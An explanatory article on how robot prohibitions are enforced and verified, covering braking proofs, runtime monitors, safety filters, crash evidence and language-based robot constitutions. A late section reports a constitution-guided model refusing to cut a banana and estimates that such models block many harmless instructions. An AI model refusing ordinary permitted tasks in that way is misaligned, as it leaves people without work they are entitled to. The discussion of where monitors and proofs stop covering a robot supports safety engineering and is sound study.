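# Verifying what robots are built not to do, and using their logs to establish what they did

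## What is a behavioural prohibition in a robot, and where does it sit?

A robot is a machine that senses its surroundings and moves in response to them. Industrial arms have done this since the second half of the twentieth century, in workplaces that engineers arrange to prevent anything unexpected. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) describes newer robots that work in less predictable settings: self-driving cars, drones, legged and humanoid machines, and the small wheeled robots that deliver food along pavements. These machines work among strangers, and their makers often reassure the public by naming something the machine will never do, such as drive into a pedestrian or carry a weapon.

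A behavioural prohibition is a statement that a robot must never do a given thing, together with whatever in the machine enforces it. Sometimes nothing does, and the prohibition exists only on paper. Checking one therefore starts with finding out where, if anywhere, the machine enforces it, which takes some knowledge of how a robot turns camera images into wheel movements.

### From sensors to motors

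Most robot software does four jobs. Sensors, such as cameras and laser scanners that measure distance by bouncing light off objects, supply raw readings. Perception software turns the readings into estimates of where the robot is, what is near it and how fast those things are moving. Planning software picks a route and a speed. Control software converts the plan into motor commands, measures how the robot moved and corrects any deviation from the plan.

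*Power-Efficient Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2025) describes a small research robot called Donkey, whose laser scanner and camera feed its perception stage. One perception program works out the position and velocity of each moving object relative to the robot and publishes them in a message named "/people". The planner reads the message and chooses a path, and the control stage turns the resulting speed commands into motor actions. A pedestrian is therefore represented in the planner's input by a few numbers in that message. If perception misses her, the message has no entry for her, and even a well-written planning rule about pedestrians cannot be applied to her.

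The four jobs run at different rates. In the drone that Gammelli and colleagues use as an illustration, object detection handles about 30 camera frames a second, the planner produces about ten plans a second and the flight controller corrects the motors about 200 times a second, while the three-dimensional map of the surroundings updates only about twice a second. Each part works from the latest output of the others, which is always somewhat out of date. *Physical AI* (2026) notes that an accurate estimate of a past state can be less useful than a rough estimate of the present one, and recommends that each stage pass on the uncertainty and validity of its estimates along with the values. A robot moving at 0.8 m/s covers 40 cm between updates of a map that refreshes twice a second, but less than 3 cm between camera frames.

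Some recent robots have no separate stages. They use a vision-language-action model, a single neural network that turns camera images and spoken or written instructions into movements. Gammelli and colleagues argue that such a robot still has to perceive, decide and act, but without clear borders between the three. The borders matter for installing a prohibition, because a network that goes straight from image to movement need not produce a list of people that a rule could be applied to.

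### One rule for a delivery robot

The running example is a delivery robot that moves along the pavement at 0.8 m/s, a slow walking pace. Its rule is to brake at 1.0 m/s² until it stands still whenever it detects a person within 1.0 m. Braking from that speed takes 0.8 seconds and 0.32 m, so in theory the robot stops well before reaching the person.

The margin depends heavily on speed. Coco Robotics, a delivery company, put its robots' top speed at about 5 miles per hour (2.2 m/s) after one of them broke a bus shelter in Chicago in March 2026, according to Fox Business' *Delivery robots shatter Chicago bus shelter glass in separate incidents*. At that speed, a robot braking at the same rate needs about 2.5 m to stop. It could follow the rule exactly and still hit a person it had detected a metre ahead.

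### Where the rule can sit

Engineers could put this rule, or something close to it, at several points between the wheels and the legal department.

The lowest place a prohibition can sit is the mechanism itself. The Danish company Mobile Industrial Robots (MiR), for example, makes wheeled robots that carry loads around factories and have spring-applied brakes. A spring presses the brake shut and electric power holds it open, so cutting the power stops the wheels whatever the software is doing. But the brake acts the same way for a person and for a pallet, and something else has to trigger it.

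One trigger on MiR's robots is a safety-rated function, meaning a protective function that the maker builds and certifies to a stated reliability. MiR's *Safety functions overview* calls it "Personnel detection", and it is close to the delivery robot's rule. Laser scanners monitor a zone around the robot that changes with its speed, and the robot stops if an unexpected object is inside the zone. It starts moving again by itself once the zone has been clear for two seconds. MiR gives the function a probability of dangerous failure of 7.36 × 10⁻⁷ per hour and Performance Level d, the second highest of five grades in the standard ISO 13849-1. At that rate, one robot running continuously would have a dangerous failure about every 155 years, and a fleet of a thousand would have one about every eight weeks.

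The rating also has conditions. The robot stops inside the zone only if its load, balance and floor grip are within specification, and muting the zones switches the function off. While they are muted, a different function stops the robot if either drive wheel exceeds 0.3 m/s.

A safety rating covers a particular function and may not cover what the machine does next. Universal Robots, which makes arms that work next to people, runs its certified limits on a safety controller separate from the standard controller that handles ordinary motion. When an arm presses too hard, the safety system stops it, and the arm then backs off slightly. The company's *Safety Functions Table* assigns the backing-off to the standard controller and excludes it from the safety function, so only the stop is rated. The table also gives tolerances for the limits, such as 50 mm/s for tool speed and 25 newtons for force,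 and anyone turning a limit into an exact requirement has to allow for them.

The planner sits above the safety-rated layer. In the MiR250, one of MiR's transport robots, a global planner computes a route across a stored map that avoids the walls, and a local planner then steers around obstacles that are missing from the map, according to a copy of the user guide on manuals.online. The delivery robot's rule could be a few lines of ordinary code in the planner that read the list of people and command a stop if any distance is under 1.0 m. A planner can apply much subtler rules than a laser zone can, because it has the map, the goal and the identity of objects. But the rule is subject to every error and delay in the perception software that supplies its data.

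A safety filter avoids part of that dependence. It sits between the robot's decision software and its motors, and changes or blocks forbidden commands. *Collision Monitor*, part of the widely used open-source navigation package Nav2, bypasses the map and the planners and checks sensor data directly against zones around the robot. An engineer can set a zone to stop the robot when more than a chosen number of obstacle points fall inside it, to cut its speed by a percentage, or to slow it so that it always stays a given number of seconds away from a collision. If several zones trigger at once, the most restrictive response applies. One check of a 360-point laser scan takes four to five milliseconds. Because the program runs on an ordinary processor with any kind of sensor, its developers claim no hard real-time safety certification for it. To a bystander it would look much like MiR's personnel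 detection, but it has no stated failure rate.

Filters can also act on a neural network's output. *VLSA* (2025) adds a layer, AEGIS, to vision-language-action models. A second model, which processes images and text, identifies objects that may obstruct the motion. Depth measurements locate these objects, and AEGIS adjusts the proposed movement to make it safe while trying to follow the instruction.

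With such models, a prohibition can also be written in ordinary language, as part of a robot constitution. This is a list of rules that the robot's AI model receives along with its instructions. Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) recall in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* that in 2009 roboticists dismissed the idea of building in Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics because the laws were in English. Language models removed that obstacle. In one of the team's examples, a robot chef is told to leave the kitchen with the stove on. The model, given the constitution, marks the instruction as a violation, cites a rule about hazards involving fire or electricity, and proposes turning off the stove first. In that exchange, only the model enforces the rule, by reading the text and applying it correctly.

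A prohibition can be vaguer still when it is only a tendency the model learned in training, with no separate rule that an engineer could point to. Google DeepMind designed its Gemini Robotics models to stop work when a person enters their operating area, but says on its page *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* that the feature "is not a guaranteed safety-rated system". The behaviour resembles that of the MiR robot, but there is no published failure rate and no zone to inspect. Google DeepMind does not rely on the tendency alone. It layers its safeguards so that each can cover gaps in the others, which it compares to stacking slices of Swiss cheese. The technical report *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes combining the model's own reasoning about safety with separate low-level systems for functions such as collision avoidance.

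Finally, a prohibition may exist only as a clause in a contract. Boston Dynamics leases Spot, a four-legged robot, to industrial and public-safety customers. Its *Spot Terms and Conditions of Lease* (2025) forbid customers to use the robot as a weapon, to enable any weapon, or to intentionally harm or intimidate a person or animal. If a customer breaches this clause, the company can cancel the lease and repossess the robot, and the usual cap on damages does not apply. Boston Dynamics also led six companies in a pledge not to weaponise their robots. *An Ethical Approach to Mobile Robots in Our Communities* explains the pledge as a response to "makeshift efforts to weaponize commercially available robots". Such efforts suggest that a contract clause does little to restrain a customer who is willing to break it.

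### What the maker says, what the software contains, what the machine does

In disputes about robots, people often confuse the maker's statement, the rule inside the machine and the machine's conduct. Evidence for one is weak evidence for the others. The contract clause for Spot is a statement, and it contains no information about the robot's software. The "Personnel detection" function reacts to any unexpected object in its zone, not only to people, so the rule is broader than its name. Conduct can also differ from the documentation. Boston Dynamics sells a research licence that lets customers program Spot joint by joint, and buyers have to acknowledge that this may make the robot behave in ways its documentation does not describe.

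A crash in Tallinn, Estonia, on 26 October 2026 shows how hard it is to tell the three apart afterwards. A delivery robot made by Starship Technologies drove onto a crossing against a red light. A bus braked sharply and hit it, and up to nine passengers were injured. Starship's Pepe Aaviksoo said the company's robots had passed the same junction more than 4,000 times, according to the news-agency report in Rhein-Zeitung's *Lieferroboter baut Unfall mit Bus und fährt weiter* (2026). That figure describes the robots' past conduct but doesn't establish what rule about red lights their software contains.

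El Cronista's *Delivery robot ran a red light, crashed and fled the scene* reports two kinds of explanation from Aaviksoo for the robot's crossing. Darkness and a lit billboard behind the traffic lights may have confused the system, and the pedestrian and vehicle signals lined up from where the robot stood. This fits a robot that had a firm rule against crossing on red but misidentified the colour of the light. Aaviksoo also suggested that the absence of approaching vehicles may have influenced the decision to cross. If so, the software was perhaps weighing the signal against the traffic, and the rule was looser than "never cross on red". An outsider cannot tell from the video taken from the bus which explanation is right.

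Even what the robot did is disputed. The city transport company says the robot left the scene before the police arrived, while Starship says it stayed for about ten minutes and then contacted its support team so that it could be moved off the road. According to ERR News' *Starship plans software changes to improve delivery robots' safety*, Aaviksoo said that the company's robots generally drive themselves but that an office-based team can take over when necessary. A person may therefore have controlled any given movement. The natural place to look for what the robot did, and whether a person was controlling it, is its log, the time-stamped record of its sensor readings, internal states, decisions and commands.

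### Proof, testing and monitoring

There are three main ways to check a prohibition, and each needs a specification, meaning the prohibition written precisely enough to compare with software or a log. The delivery robot's rule is almost precise enough, but it leaves out which point on the robot the metre is measured from and how much delay is acceptable between detecting a person and braking.

Proof, or formal verification, is a mathematical demonstration that a model of the system, or its code, meets the specification in every case the model allows. Testing means putting the robot, or a simulation of it, through chosen situations and observing what happens, and its results cover only the situations tried. Monitoring happens during real operation: a runtime monitor is software that watches the running robot and reports when it breaks the specification. A monitor does not intervene, which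 is what separates it from a safety filter. Nav2 supplies both. Its Collision Detector uses much the same zones as the Collision Monitor but never touches the robot's speed and only sends out a message, which might sound an alarm. (The names are unhelpful, since the Collision Monitor is the filter.)

Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues (2019) argue in their survey, *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems*, that testing and simulation alone are not enough for robots whose software makes decisions in safety-critical settings, and that certification also needs proof. The survey also covers RV-BIP, a tool that generates runtime monitors from a formal description and that researchers applied to an autonomous rover. Proof and runtime monitoring can thus use the same formal description. They also share a weakness, because a monitor that relies on the robot's own perception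 software to detect people will miss anyone that software misses.

### If the robot hits someone

Suppose the delivery robot strikes a pedestrian. Whether it broke its rule is a separate question from whether breaking the rule caused the harm, as simple arithmetic shows.

A robot can keep its rule and still hit someone. Suppose it is travelling at 0.8 m/s when a person steps out 0.25 m in front of it. It brakes at once at the full 1.0 m/s², but it needs 0.32 m to stop, so it hits the person at about 0.37 m/s. If worn brakes deliver only 0.9 m/s², the robot breaks its rule and hits the person at about 0.44 m/s. The breach makes the impact harder but does not cause the collision, since a robot in perfect order would also have hit the person. If the cameras fail to detect the person at all, the robot hits them at its full 0.8 m/s. Its maker could still truthfully report that the rule held, because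 the rule begins with the words "when it detects a person".

Both questions arise in a lawsuit over a delivery robot. Trudy Perez, a parking attendant at Arizona State University, was 73 when a Starship robot crossed in front of her in the autumn of 2023. KYMA's *Arizona woman sues food delivery robot company for injuries* (2026) reports that, according to her complaint, she walked behind the robot and it reversed and knocked her down. The university police report adds that it drove away and then reversed a second time. Investigators would look to the robot's records to find out whether its software contained a rule about reversing towards people and whether its sensors registered Perez. Starship gave the police video from the robot. The extent of the harm needs separate evidence. The officer noted a cut on her arm, and the complaint attributes a spinal fracture, diagnosed later, to the fall.

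The cause of the Tallinn accident will also decide who finally pays. Lauri Potsepp of the Estonian Motor Insurance Bureau told ERR News that the bus's insurer compensates passengers regardless of fault, but may recover the money from the robot's owner if the robot or its operator turns out to have caused the accident.

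## How can control software be proved to obey a prohibition?

Simple arithmetic shows what the delivery robot's 1.0 m braking rule does when one pedestrian steps out 0.25 m ahead, but the robot will meet thousands of people at distances and speeds nobody chose in advance. Formal verification can cover all these cases because it uses symbols instead of particular numbers. An engineer writes the prohibition as a formula, describes the robot and its surroundings mathematically, finds a condition that stays true whatever happens, and proves that this condition rules out the forbidden event.

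Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2017) followed these steps for wheeled robots in *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*. They used KeYmaera X, a theorem prover (a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof) designed for machines whose software makes decisions at intervals while physical processes continue in between.

### The formula and the model

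No maker can prove that a robot will never touch anyone, since a person can always walk into a parked machine. The specification therefore has to separate collisions that the robot causes from collisions that others cause. Mitsch and colleagues use a property called passive safety: whenever the robot is moving, its distance from every obstacle is greater than zero. If v is the robot's speed, p its position and o the nearest point of the obstacle, the formula is

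v ≠ 0 → ‖p − o‖ > 0

It permits contact as long as the robot is at rest at the time.

The model is a loop that alternates between the controller's decisions and the robot's motion under physical laws. The controller can always brake at the rate b. It can also stay at rest if the robot is already stopped, or choose a new path and accelerate at the rate A if the distance to the obstacle passes a test. The robot then moves for at most ε seconds before the controller chooses again. The obstacle can move in any direction at any speed up to V and change direction instantly, which makes it more agile than any real pedestrian.

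The delivery robot's rule left open the delay between detecting a person and braking, which the model represents as ε. The rule also left open where on the robot to measure distance from. The model shrinks the robot to a point and enlarges the obstacles to match, so the distance is in effect measured from the robot's outer edge.

### The condition that stays true

What remains is to choose the distance test. A moving robot must always have enough room to brake to a standstill while a person keeps walking towards it. Braking from speed v takes v/b seconds and v²/2b metres, and in that time the person covers up to Vv/b metres. So whenever the robot is moving, this should hold:

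distance > v²/2b + Vv/b

An invariant is a condition that holds at the start and remains true after every pass through the loop. If the delivery robot is moving at v = 0.8 m/s and can brake at b = 1.0 m/s², and a person is walking towards it at V = 1.6 m/s, the invariant requires a gap of at least 0.32 + 1.28 = 1.60 m, which is the robot's stopping distance plus the distance the person walks while it stops.

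The proof starts with the robot at rest, where the invariant holds because it applies only to a moving robot. The proof must then show that none of the controller's options can break the invariant. Staying at rest cannot break it, for the same reason. If the robot brakes for t seconds, the gap shrinks by at most vt − bt²/2 through the robot's movement and Vt through the person's. The required distance, recalculated for the lower speed v − bt, shrinks by the sum of these two amounts, so a gap that was large enough before braking is still large enough afterwards.

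Accelerating could break the invariant, which is why it needs a test. Suppose the delivery robot accelerates at A = 0.5 m/s² and decides every ε = 0.1 s. In one cycle its speed can rise from 0.80 to 0.85 m/s, and at 0.85 m/s the invariant requires 1.72 m. During that tenth of a second the robot and the person can also come 0.24 m closer together. The robot may therefore accelerate only if the gap is more than 1.72 + 0.24 = 1.96 m. In symbols, the test is

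distance > v²/2b + Vv/b + (A/b + 1)(Aε²/2 + ε(v + V))

Finally, the invariant implies passive safety. If the robot is moving, the invariant's right-hand side is positive, so the distance is positive too.

Curved paths make the full proof harder, so Mitsch and colleagues show that the robot stays inside a square around its previous position. This makes the test stricter than necessary in some directions, because the gap must exceed the required distance along one of two fixed axes. A person standing diagonally to those axes may have to be about 2.78 m away instead of 1.96 m. The human input to the passive-safety proof was a 12-line script, which KeYmaera X expanded into about 52,000 elementary steps and ran in 268 seconds.

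### What the formula implies for the 1.0 m rule

The theorem holds for all values of the symbols, so a maker can use its own robot's figures in the test. The table does this for the delivery robot, with A, b and ε as above.

| Robot's speed (m/s) | Person's top speed (m/s) | Required distance (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.44 |
| 0.8 | 0.58 | 1.0 |
| 0.8 | 1.6 | 1.96 |
| 0.39 | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| 2.2 | 1.6 | 6.5 |

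A threshold of 1.0 m is more than enough for a person standing still, but only about half of what passive safety needs for a person walking towards the robot at 1.6 m/s. Suppose the robot is cruising at 0.8 m/s and one check finds the person just beyond 1.0 m. The robot starts braking a tenth of a second later and is still moving at about 0.46 m/s when the two meet, even though it has followed its rule exactly. To keep the 1.0 m threshold and be at rest on contact, it would have to drive at no more than about 0.39 m/s.

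Part of the 1.96 m allows for the possibility that the robot is still speeding up. Mitsch and colleagues prove a second version that uses the acceleration the controller actually chooses, which gives 1.84 m for a robot holding a steady 0.8 m/s. The last row uses roughly the top speed that Coco Robotics gave for its delivery robots. No fixed threshold suits both 0.39 m/s and 2.2 m/s, so it makes sense that MiR's scanner zones change with speed.

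A robot that had to keep almost 2 m from every walking pedestrian would spend much of its time standing still on a busy pavement. Mitsch and colleagues found a similar problem in doorways. The highest safe speed is zero when the clearance is 0.25 m, obstacles may move at 2 m/s, and the robot accelerates and brakes at 2 m/s² with a 0.1 s cycle. Because a controller that never moves satisfies every safety formula, the team also proved that its robots can make progress. For example, the robot can cross an intersection if the other vehicle keeps moving at some minimum speed and does not park in the middle.

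Attempts at proof also reveal mistakes. The model is based on the dynamic window algorithm, a well-known obstacle avoidance method published in 1997. The algorithm's original definition of a safe speed leaves out the controller's reaction time. For a stationary obstacle, this definition allows the delivery robot 0.32 m where it needs 0.44 m. KeYmaera's *Case Study* on mobile and surgical robots describes a more serious case, in which researchers proved that an existing control algorithm was unsafe in general and identified exactly what could go wrong. They then designed a replacement, with a machine-checked proof that it is safe for all possible inputs.

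### Contact with a robot at rest

Passive safety is weak in that a robot can satisfy it by stopping directly in front of a cyclist, or on a crossing in front of a bus. The intuition, as Mitsch and colleagues describe it, is that if the robot was stationary, the moving party must be to blame for the collision. That is hard to accept when the moving party had no room to react.

They therefore also prove a stronger property, passive friendly safety, which requires the robot to also leave others enough room to stop. This adds V²/(2bₒ) + τV to the required distance, where bₒ is the other party's braking rate and τ is their reaction time. If a pedestrian takes half a second to react and slows at 2 m/s² (illustrative figures), this adds 1.44 m, bringing the delivery robot's total to 3.40 m.

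A further variant, passive orientation safety, makes the robot responsible only for what its sensors can cover. The robot must be able to stop before it leaves the area it could see when it chose its path, and anyone who comes from outside that area has to avoid the robot. This exception covers the pedestrian who steps out from a hidden doorway 0.25 m ahead, so a maker could have a valid proof of "collision avoidance" for a robot that hits her. Readers of such a claim need to know which of these properties the proof establishes.

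### Proving what a robot decides

Some prohibitions, such as the rule against crossing on red, concern choices more than distances. For these, Michael Fisher, Louise Dennis and their colleagues have developed a method that puts the robot's high-level decisions into a small, separate program and applies model checking to it. Model checking software explores every possible run of a program or model and looks for one that breaks the specification.

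*Safe-ROS* (Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis, 2025) gives a small example. A four-wheeled AgileX Scout Mini robot inspects a mock nuclear site using ordinary, unverified navigation software. A separate decision program supervises the robot and has one requirement, that the robot must stop immediately if it detects an obstacle within 5 cm. The program stores facts, called beliefs, that can trigger plans, and it has only one plan. When the belief "too close" appears, the program issues a stop command and then adds the belief "stopped".

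The model checker confirmed that whenever the program believes it is too close, it eventually believes it has stopped. The original requirement's "immediately" became "eventually" because the model checker cannot express explicit timing. The check also leaves out the laser scanner, whose data the researchers replaced with ready-made beliefs to study the decision logic alone. Finally, "stopped" is a belief that the program itself adds after it sends the command, so the property would hold even on a robot whose brakes had failed.

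The result is a proof that the program always makes the right decision given certain information, whereas the braking proof is about outcomes in a model of the physical world. If a robot hits an obstacle while running the verified program, the decision logic is unlikely to be the cause, and investigators can look at the scanner, the link to the motors and the brakes. The proof cannot establish whether the robot was running the verified program.

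The researchers also tested the complete robot. In simulation the stop function triggered so often that they had to adjust the navigation software to keep the robot away from unsafe areas. In the laboratory they moved cones and barrels into its way, and it stopped every time. These tests supply physical evidence that the model checking did not, but only for the situations the team tried. The threshold would not suit every robot. One that brakes at 1.0 m/s² can stop within 5 cm only from about 0.3 m/s or less, even if it reacts instantly.

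### Monitors generated from a specification

Engineers can write a runtime monitor by hand, but generating it from the formal specification with a tool removes one opportunity for error.

*A Verification Methodology for Safety Assurance of RAS* (Adam, Anisi and Ribeiro, 2025) uses both proof and monitoring for a farm robot that treats strawberry plants with UVC light, which can injure the eyes. Camera software classifies each person it detects as trained or untrained and places them in a green, yellow or red zone. Five requirements determine how the robot responds. It sounds an alert for a trained person in the green zone. It also slows down for an untrained person in the green zone or a trained person in the yellow zone. It switches off the lamp and stops for an untrained person in the yellow zone or anyone in the red zone.

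The team modelled the safety controller as a set of interacting state machines and used a model checker to compare it with the requirements. The checker verified all five within seconds. In every run the model allows, the right response follows a detection within two time units, assuming detections change no more than once per unit. For the monitors, the engineers enter requirements in structured English in a tool called FRET, which translates them into logic, and a second tool, Ogma, turns the logic into C code for the robot. Adam and colleagues report no results from running these monitors, so their work shows that the method can produce code but not how well the monitors perform on a farm. The requirements were also written out separately for the proof and the monitors, so an error in one version may not appear in the other.

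*Predictive Varanus* (Ferrando, Luckcuck and Ribeiro, 2026) monitors a nuclear-inspection rover with the model from the design stage, rather than a separately written one. The rover patrols a simulated waste store and measures radiation at a series of waypoints. It may carry on after a green reading, but after an orange or red one it must return to the entrance and abort the mission. The model describes every permitted sequence of events, and the monitor checks each new event against it.

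The researchers ran it 27 times. When the rover carried on after a red reading, the monitor rejected the run at the first illegal event. When the rover behaved correctly, the monitor could sometimes determine the outcome early, because every permitted continuation led to the same result. In a normal mission, which ended at event 25, it determined at event 17 that the rover would visit all the waypoints, as required. After a red reading, it determined two events before the abort that the mission could not be completed.

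The early verdicts are of limited use for a prohibition, because they hold only if the rover keeps to the model and so cannot predict that it is about to break its rule. On the illegal run, the monitor reported the violation only when it happened.

To prevent a forbidden action, a monitor must be able to intervene, which makes it a kind of safety filter. Paltrinieri and Ferrando (2026), in *ROSMonitoring in Action*, built one for a simulated wheeled robot with an arm. One of its rules forbids opening the gripper while the robot is driving. The navigation and arm programs are independent, so neither could enforce this rule alone. Without the monitor, a command to open the gripper two metres into a five-metre trip made the robot drop the box it was carrying. When the monitor was running, it blocked the command and the robot drove on with the box.

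The monitor can block a command before the robot accepts it, but afterwards it has to send a cancellation. Blocking the progress messages from a running task does not stop the task.

Monitoring also takes time, which adds to the delay ε in the braking formula. On the rover, the monitor needed a negligible 1.84 milliseconds per event. In a stress test with a dense artificial model of 200 states, it needed more than 700 milliseconds per event, in which time a delivery robot travels over half a metre. Prediction took almost all of that time, while the plain comparison with the model took less than a millisecond.

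### Where a proof stops covering the machine

A robot can be dangerous even when the proof about its software is correct, most basically because the specification is wrong. A theorem prover will confirm that a robot brakes whenever it detects someone within 1.0 m, even if 1.0 m is too short. Software can find some specification mistakes. *Plenty to FRET About* (2026) describes the requirements for a robot that helps people to dress. An automatic check for sets of requirements that no robot could satisfy together found conflicts and missing assumptions, which the team then revised. Such a check cannot detect requirements that are consistent but wrong.

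Stopping is a common example, because specifications tend to treat a stationary robot as a safe one. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) models a nuclear-inspection robot that halts in place once its radiation dose passes a critical threshold. That may be the best available choice, but it leaves the robot in the radiation, and someone has to retrieve it. Benjumea and colleagues warn that their own robot could stop next to a hazard.

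A proof can also rest on a wrong model. Mitsch and colleagues assume that the brakes deliver at least b and that nobody moves faster than V. The formulas can allow for some errors if an engineer can put a limit on them. The delivery robot's required distance grows by about 19 cm if worn brakes may deliver only 90 per cent of their rated force, and by 10 cm if the robot's estimate of its own position may be 10 cm out. But the model leaves out some behaviour altogether. In the basic version the robot only drives forward, so the theorem could not help with a claim like Trudy Perez's, that a delivery robot reversed into her.

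Mitsch and colleagues reply that a monitor can check the proof's assumptions while the robot runs. KeYmaera X converts the verified model into a formula in ordinary arithmetic, which the robot's computer evaluates repeatedly using the latest and previous readings. The formula checks that the obstacle's measured speed is no more than V, that the controller chose a permitted option, and that, if it chose to accelerate, the distance passed the test. If any check fails, the robot takes a fail-safe action such as stopping or cutting its power. This means the controller no longer has to be verified. It can be any planner, including a neural network, as long as the monitor examines each of its decisions.

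Runtime monitoring works well for slow drift and controller errors but less well for surprises, because detecting that a guarantee no longer applies does not restore it. Suppose a cyclist approaches the delivery robot at 5 m/s, when the proof assumed 1.6 m/s. At the cyclist's actual speed, the formula would have required a separation of 5.19 m. If the robot first measures that speed when the cyclist is 1.96 m away, the monitor correctly reports a broken assumption and the robot brakes. They collide about 0.35 seconds later, with the robot still moving at 0.45 m/s.

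The code on the robot may also differ from the model. In the inspection robot, a short Python program passes on the navigation software's speed commands, or replaces them with zero when the supervisor requests a stop. Benjumea and colleagues proved this behaviour for a version they rewrote in Dafny, a language designed for proofs. In the Dafny version, a stop request stays in force until a message cancels it. According to the paper, however, the real program resumes when no new stop requests arrive. Presumably some further logic handles this, and the proof does not cover it.

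Researchers can close this gap by proving properties of the code itself. Mitsch and colleagues cite earlier work that verified a C program for the dynamic window algorithm. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (2026) describes a tool that generates C code for monitors and proves that the code matches its specification. NASA's Langley Research Center has flown such monitors on drones, where they warned of dangerous mode changes, such as switching to autopilot without a GPS signal. The proof covered only part of the case for safety, and the team relied on randomised tests for evidence that the monitors would not crash or use too much time or memory.

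Faulty perception is the hardest gap to close, because a monitor often shares the robot's own perception software. The strawberry robot's camera software classified people correctly 94 per cent of the time in laboratory tests. If it labels an untrained visitor in the yellow zone as trained, the robot sounds an alert and slows down but leaves the lamp on. All five verified requirements still hold, because each begins with what the software detects. On the inspection robot, the supervisor and the navigation software share one laser scanner and one computer. Benjumea and colleagues regard this as a compromise for a prototype, and say that a finished system should ideally use separate processors and redundant sensors.

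## Can a prohibition on a learned robot model be verified?

The braking proof worked because the controller had only a few options, and the theorem prover could check each one. A vision-language-action model has no such list of options. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026) defines this kind of model as a conditional probability distribution, π(a | o, l). Given the robot's observations o and an instruction l, the network assigns a probability to each movement a. The network's numerical parameters determine those probabilities, and OpenVLA, an open model, has seven billion parameters.

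Engineers set the parameters mostly by imitation. They record a robot doing tasks correctly, often while a person steers it remotely, and adjust the parameters to make the recorded movements as probable as possible. They do this by minimising the sum of −log π(a | o, l) over the recordings, which has no term for a forbidden movement. A model trained this way may keep clear of people because the demonstrators did, but it has no distance setting that an engineer could change from 1.0 m to 2.0 m. The recordings also contain few examples of the situations where a prohibition matters most. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2026) notes that real-world datasets rarely contain catastrophic failures.

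A proof requires a precise specification, which can be hard to write. To prove that the network brakes whenever a person is within 1.0 m, an engineer would first have to define the set of all camera images that show a person within 1.0 m, and there is no formula for that set. It may also be impossible to prove that a robot never makes a forbidden movement. Some models pick movements the way a language model picks words, from a fixed vocabulary, and the usual method gives every entry a probability above zero. If the robot samples from those probabilities, any forbidden movement in the vocabulary remains possible, and the most anyone could prove is that it is very unlikely.

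### Rules written in ordinary language

An inspector can at least read a robot constitution. Sermanet and colleagues had AI models write most of the rules for theirs. They began with images of ordinary household and office tasks, recorded by robots or by people wearing cameras. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model that handles images and text, proposed a change that would make each scene risky, such as adding a small child or a chainsaw, and an image generator made the change. Gemini then invented instructions for the altered scene, some desirable and some not, and wrote rules against the undesirable ones. One rule reads, "I shall never point a running chainsaw at any living being".

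This produces thousands of overlapping rules. In the most successful method of combining them, a program goes through the list and keeps a rule only if the constitution does not already cover it and it creates no ethical conflict. A language model then looks for a situation in which following a rule would give a bad result, and amends the rule to deal with it. Asimov's First Law, for example, forbids a robot to injure a human, which would stop a robot surgeon from operating. The amended version tells the robot to minimise harm, which is more sensible but harder to check. An investigator can often establish whether a robot injured someone, but to decide whether it minimised harm, they must compare what it did with everything else it could have done.

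The software applies the constitution by putting its text before the request and prompting the model to output whether a given instruction violates the constitution. The reason it outputs, as in the robot chef example, may not be the cause of its answer.

### What the 84.3 per cent measures

Sermanet and colleagues built the ASIMOV benchmark to score constitutions. It pairs situations with instructions. The situations include images like the ones above, text descriptions based on injury reports from about 100 American hospitals, and ethical dilemmas, many of them from science fiction. The benchmark contains about 2.9 million instructions, nearly all of them for generating rules. The validation set has only 2,273 instructions and 1,140 human labels.

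The score, which the researchers call alignment, is the percentage of instructions on which the model's verdict matches the human one. They scored each constitution in two modes. In normal mode, the model applied the constitution. In "adversary" mode, they told it to swap good and bad but still follow the constitution strictly, so that correct answers had to come from the text. The table gives some of their results for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

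| Constitution | Characters | Normal (%) | Adversary (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 83.6 | 33.6 | 58.6 |
| Asimov's Three Laws | 370 | 85.1 | 65.1 | 75.1 |
| Two-rule "Good Person" text, amended once | 929 | 88.8 | 61.3 | 75.1 |
| 32 generated rules, amended twice | 12,545 | 85.8 | 78.9 | 82.3 |
| 128 generated rules, amended ten times | 297,982 | 87.7 | 80.9 | 84.3 |

The top alignment rate of 84.3 per cent is therefore an average over the two modes. In normal mode, the winning constitution beat the model with no constitution by only about four points. That comparison is loose, because the model with no constitution had to answer a vaguer question, whether the instruction was undesirable. Two short rules did slightly better than the winning constitution in this mode. Long, specific rules help most when the model's own judgement is unreliable. But the winning constitution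 is about as long as a short novel, which makes it slow to process and hard for people to read and correct, undermining the main advantage of having a constitution.

No robot moves in this test, so the score does not measure how often a moving robot would break a rule. A robot can carry out an acceptable instruction, such as passing someone a cup, in a dangerous way. The errors also include harmless instructions that the model wrongly blocked. In a live demonstration, the model objected to cutting a banana because a rule protected fragile items. Suppose a household robot receives 1,000 instructions, ten of them dangerous, and the model judges both kinds correctly 87.7 per cent of the time. It would let through about one dangerous instruction and block about 122 harmless ones. These numbers would be quite different with another mix of instructions. Sermanet's team says its constitutions are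 for research and not for deployments that need safety guarantees.

A later version, ASIMOV-2.0, comes closer to testing a prohibition because it includes limits specific to a particular robot body, such as how much force it may use. *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing deployed robots, reports that every major model tested had a violation rate of at least 30 per cent when it had to reason about the body's limits, physics and images together. The models included GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, which are now more than a year old.

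### Gemini Robotics 2

Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2 in July 2026. In this system, a vision-language-action model moves the robot, and a reasoning model, Gemini Robotics ER 2, plans the task and calls the first model for each step. Developers can therefore put a prohibition in the reasoning model, which supervises the movements but does not produce them.

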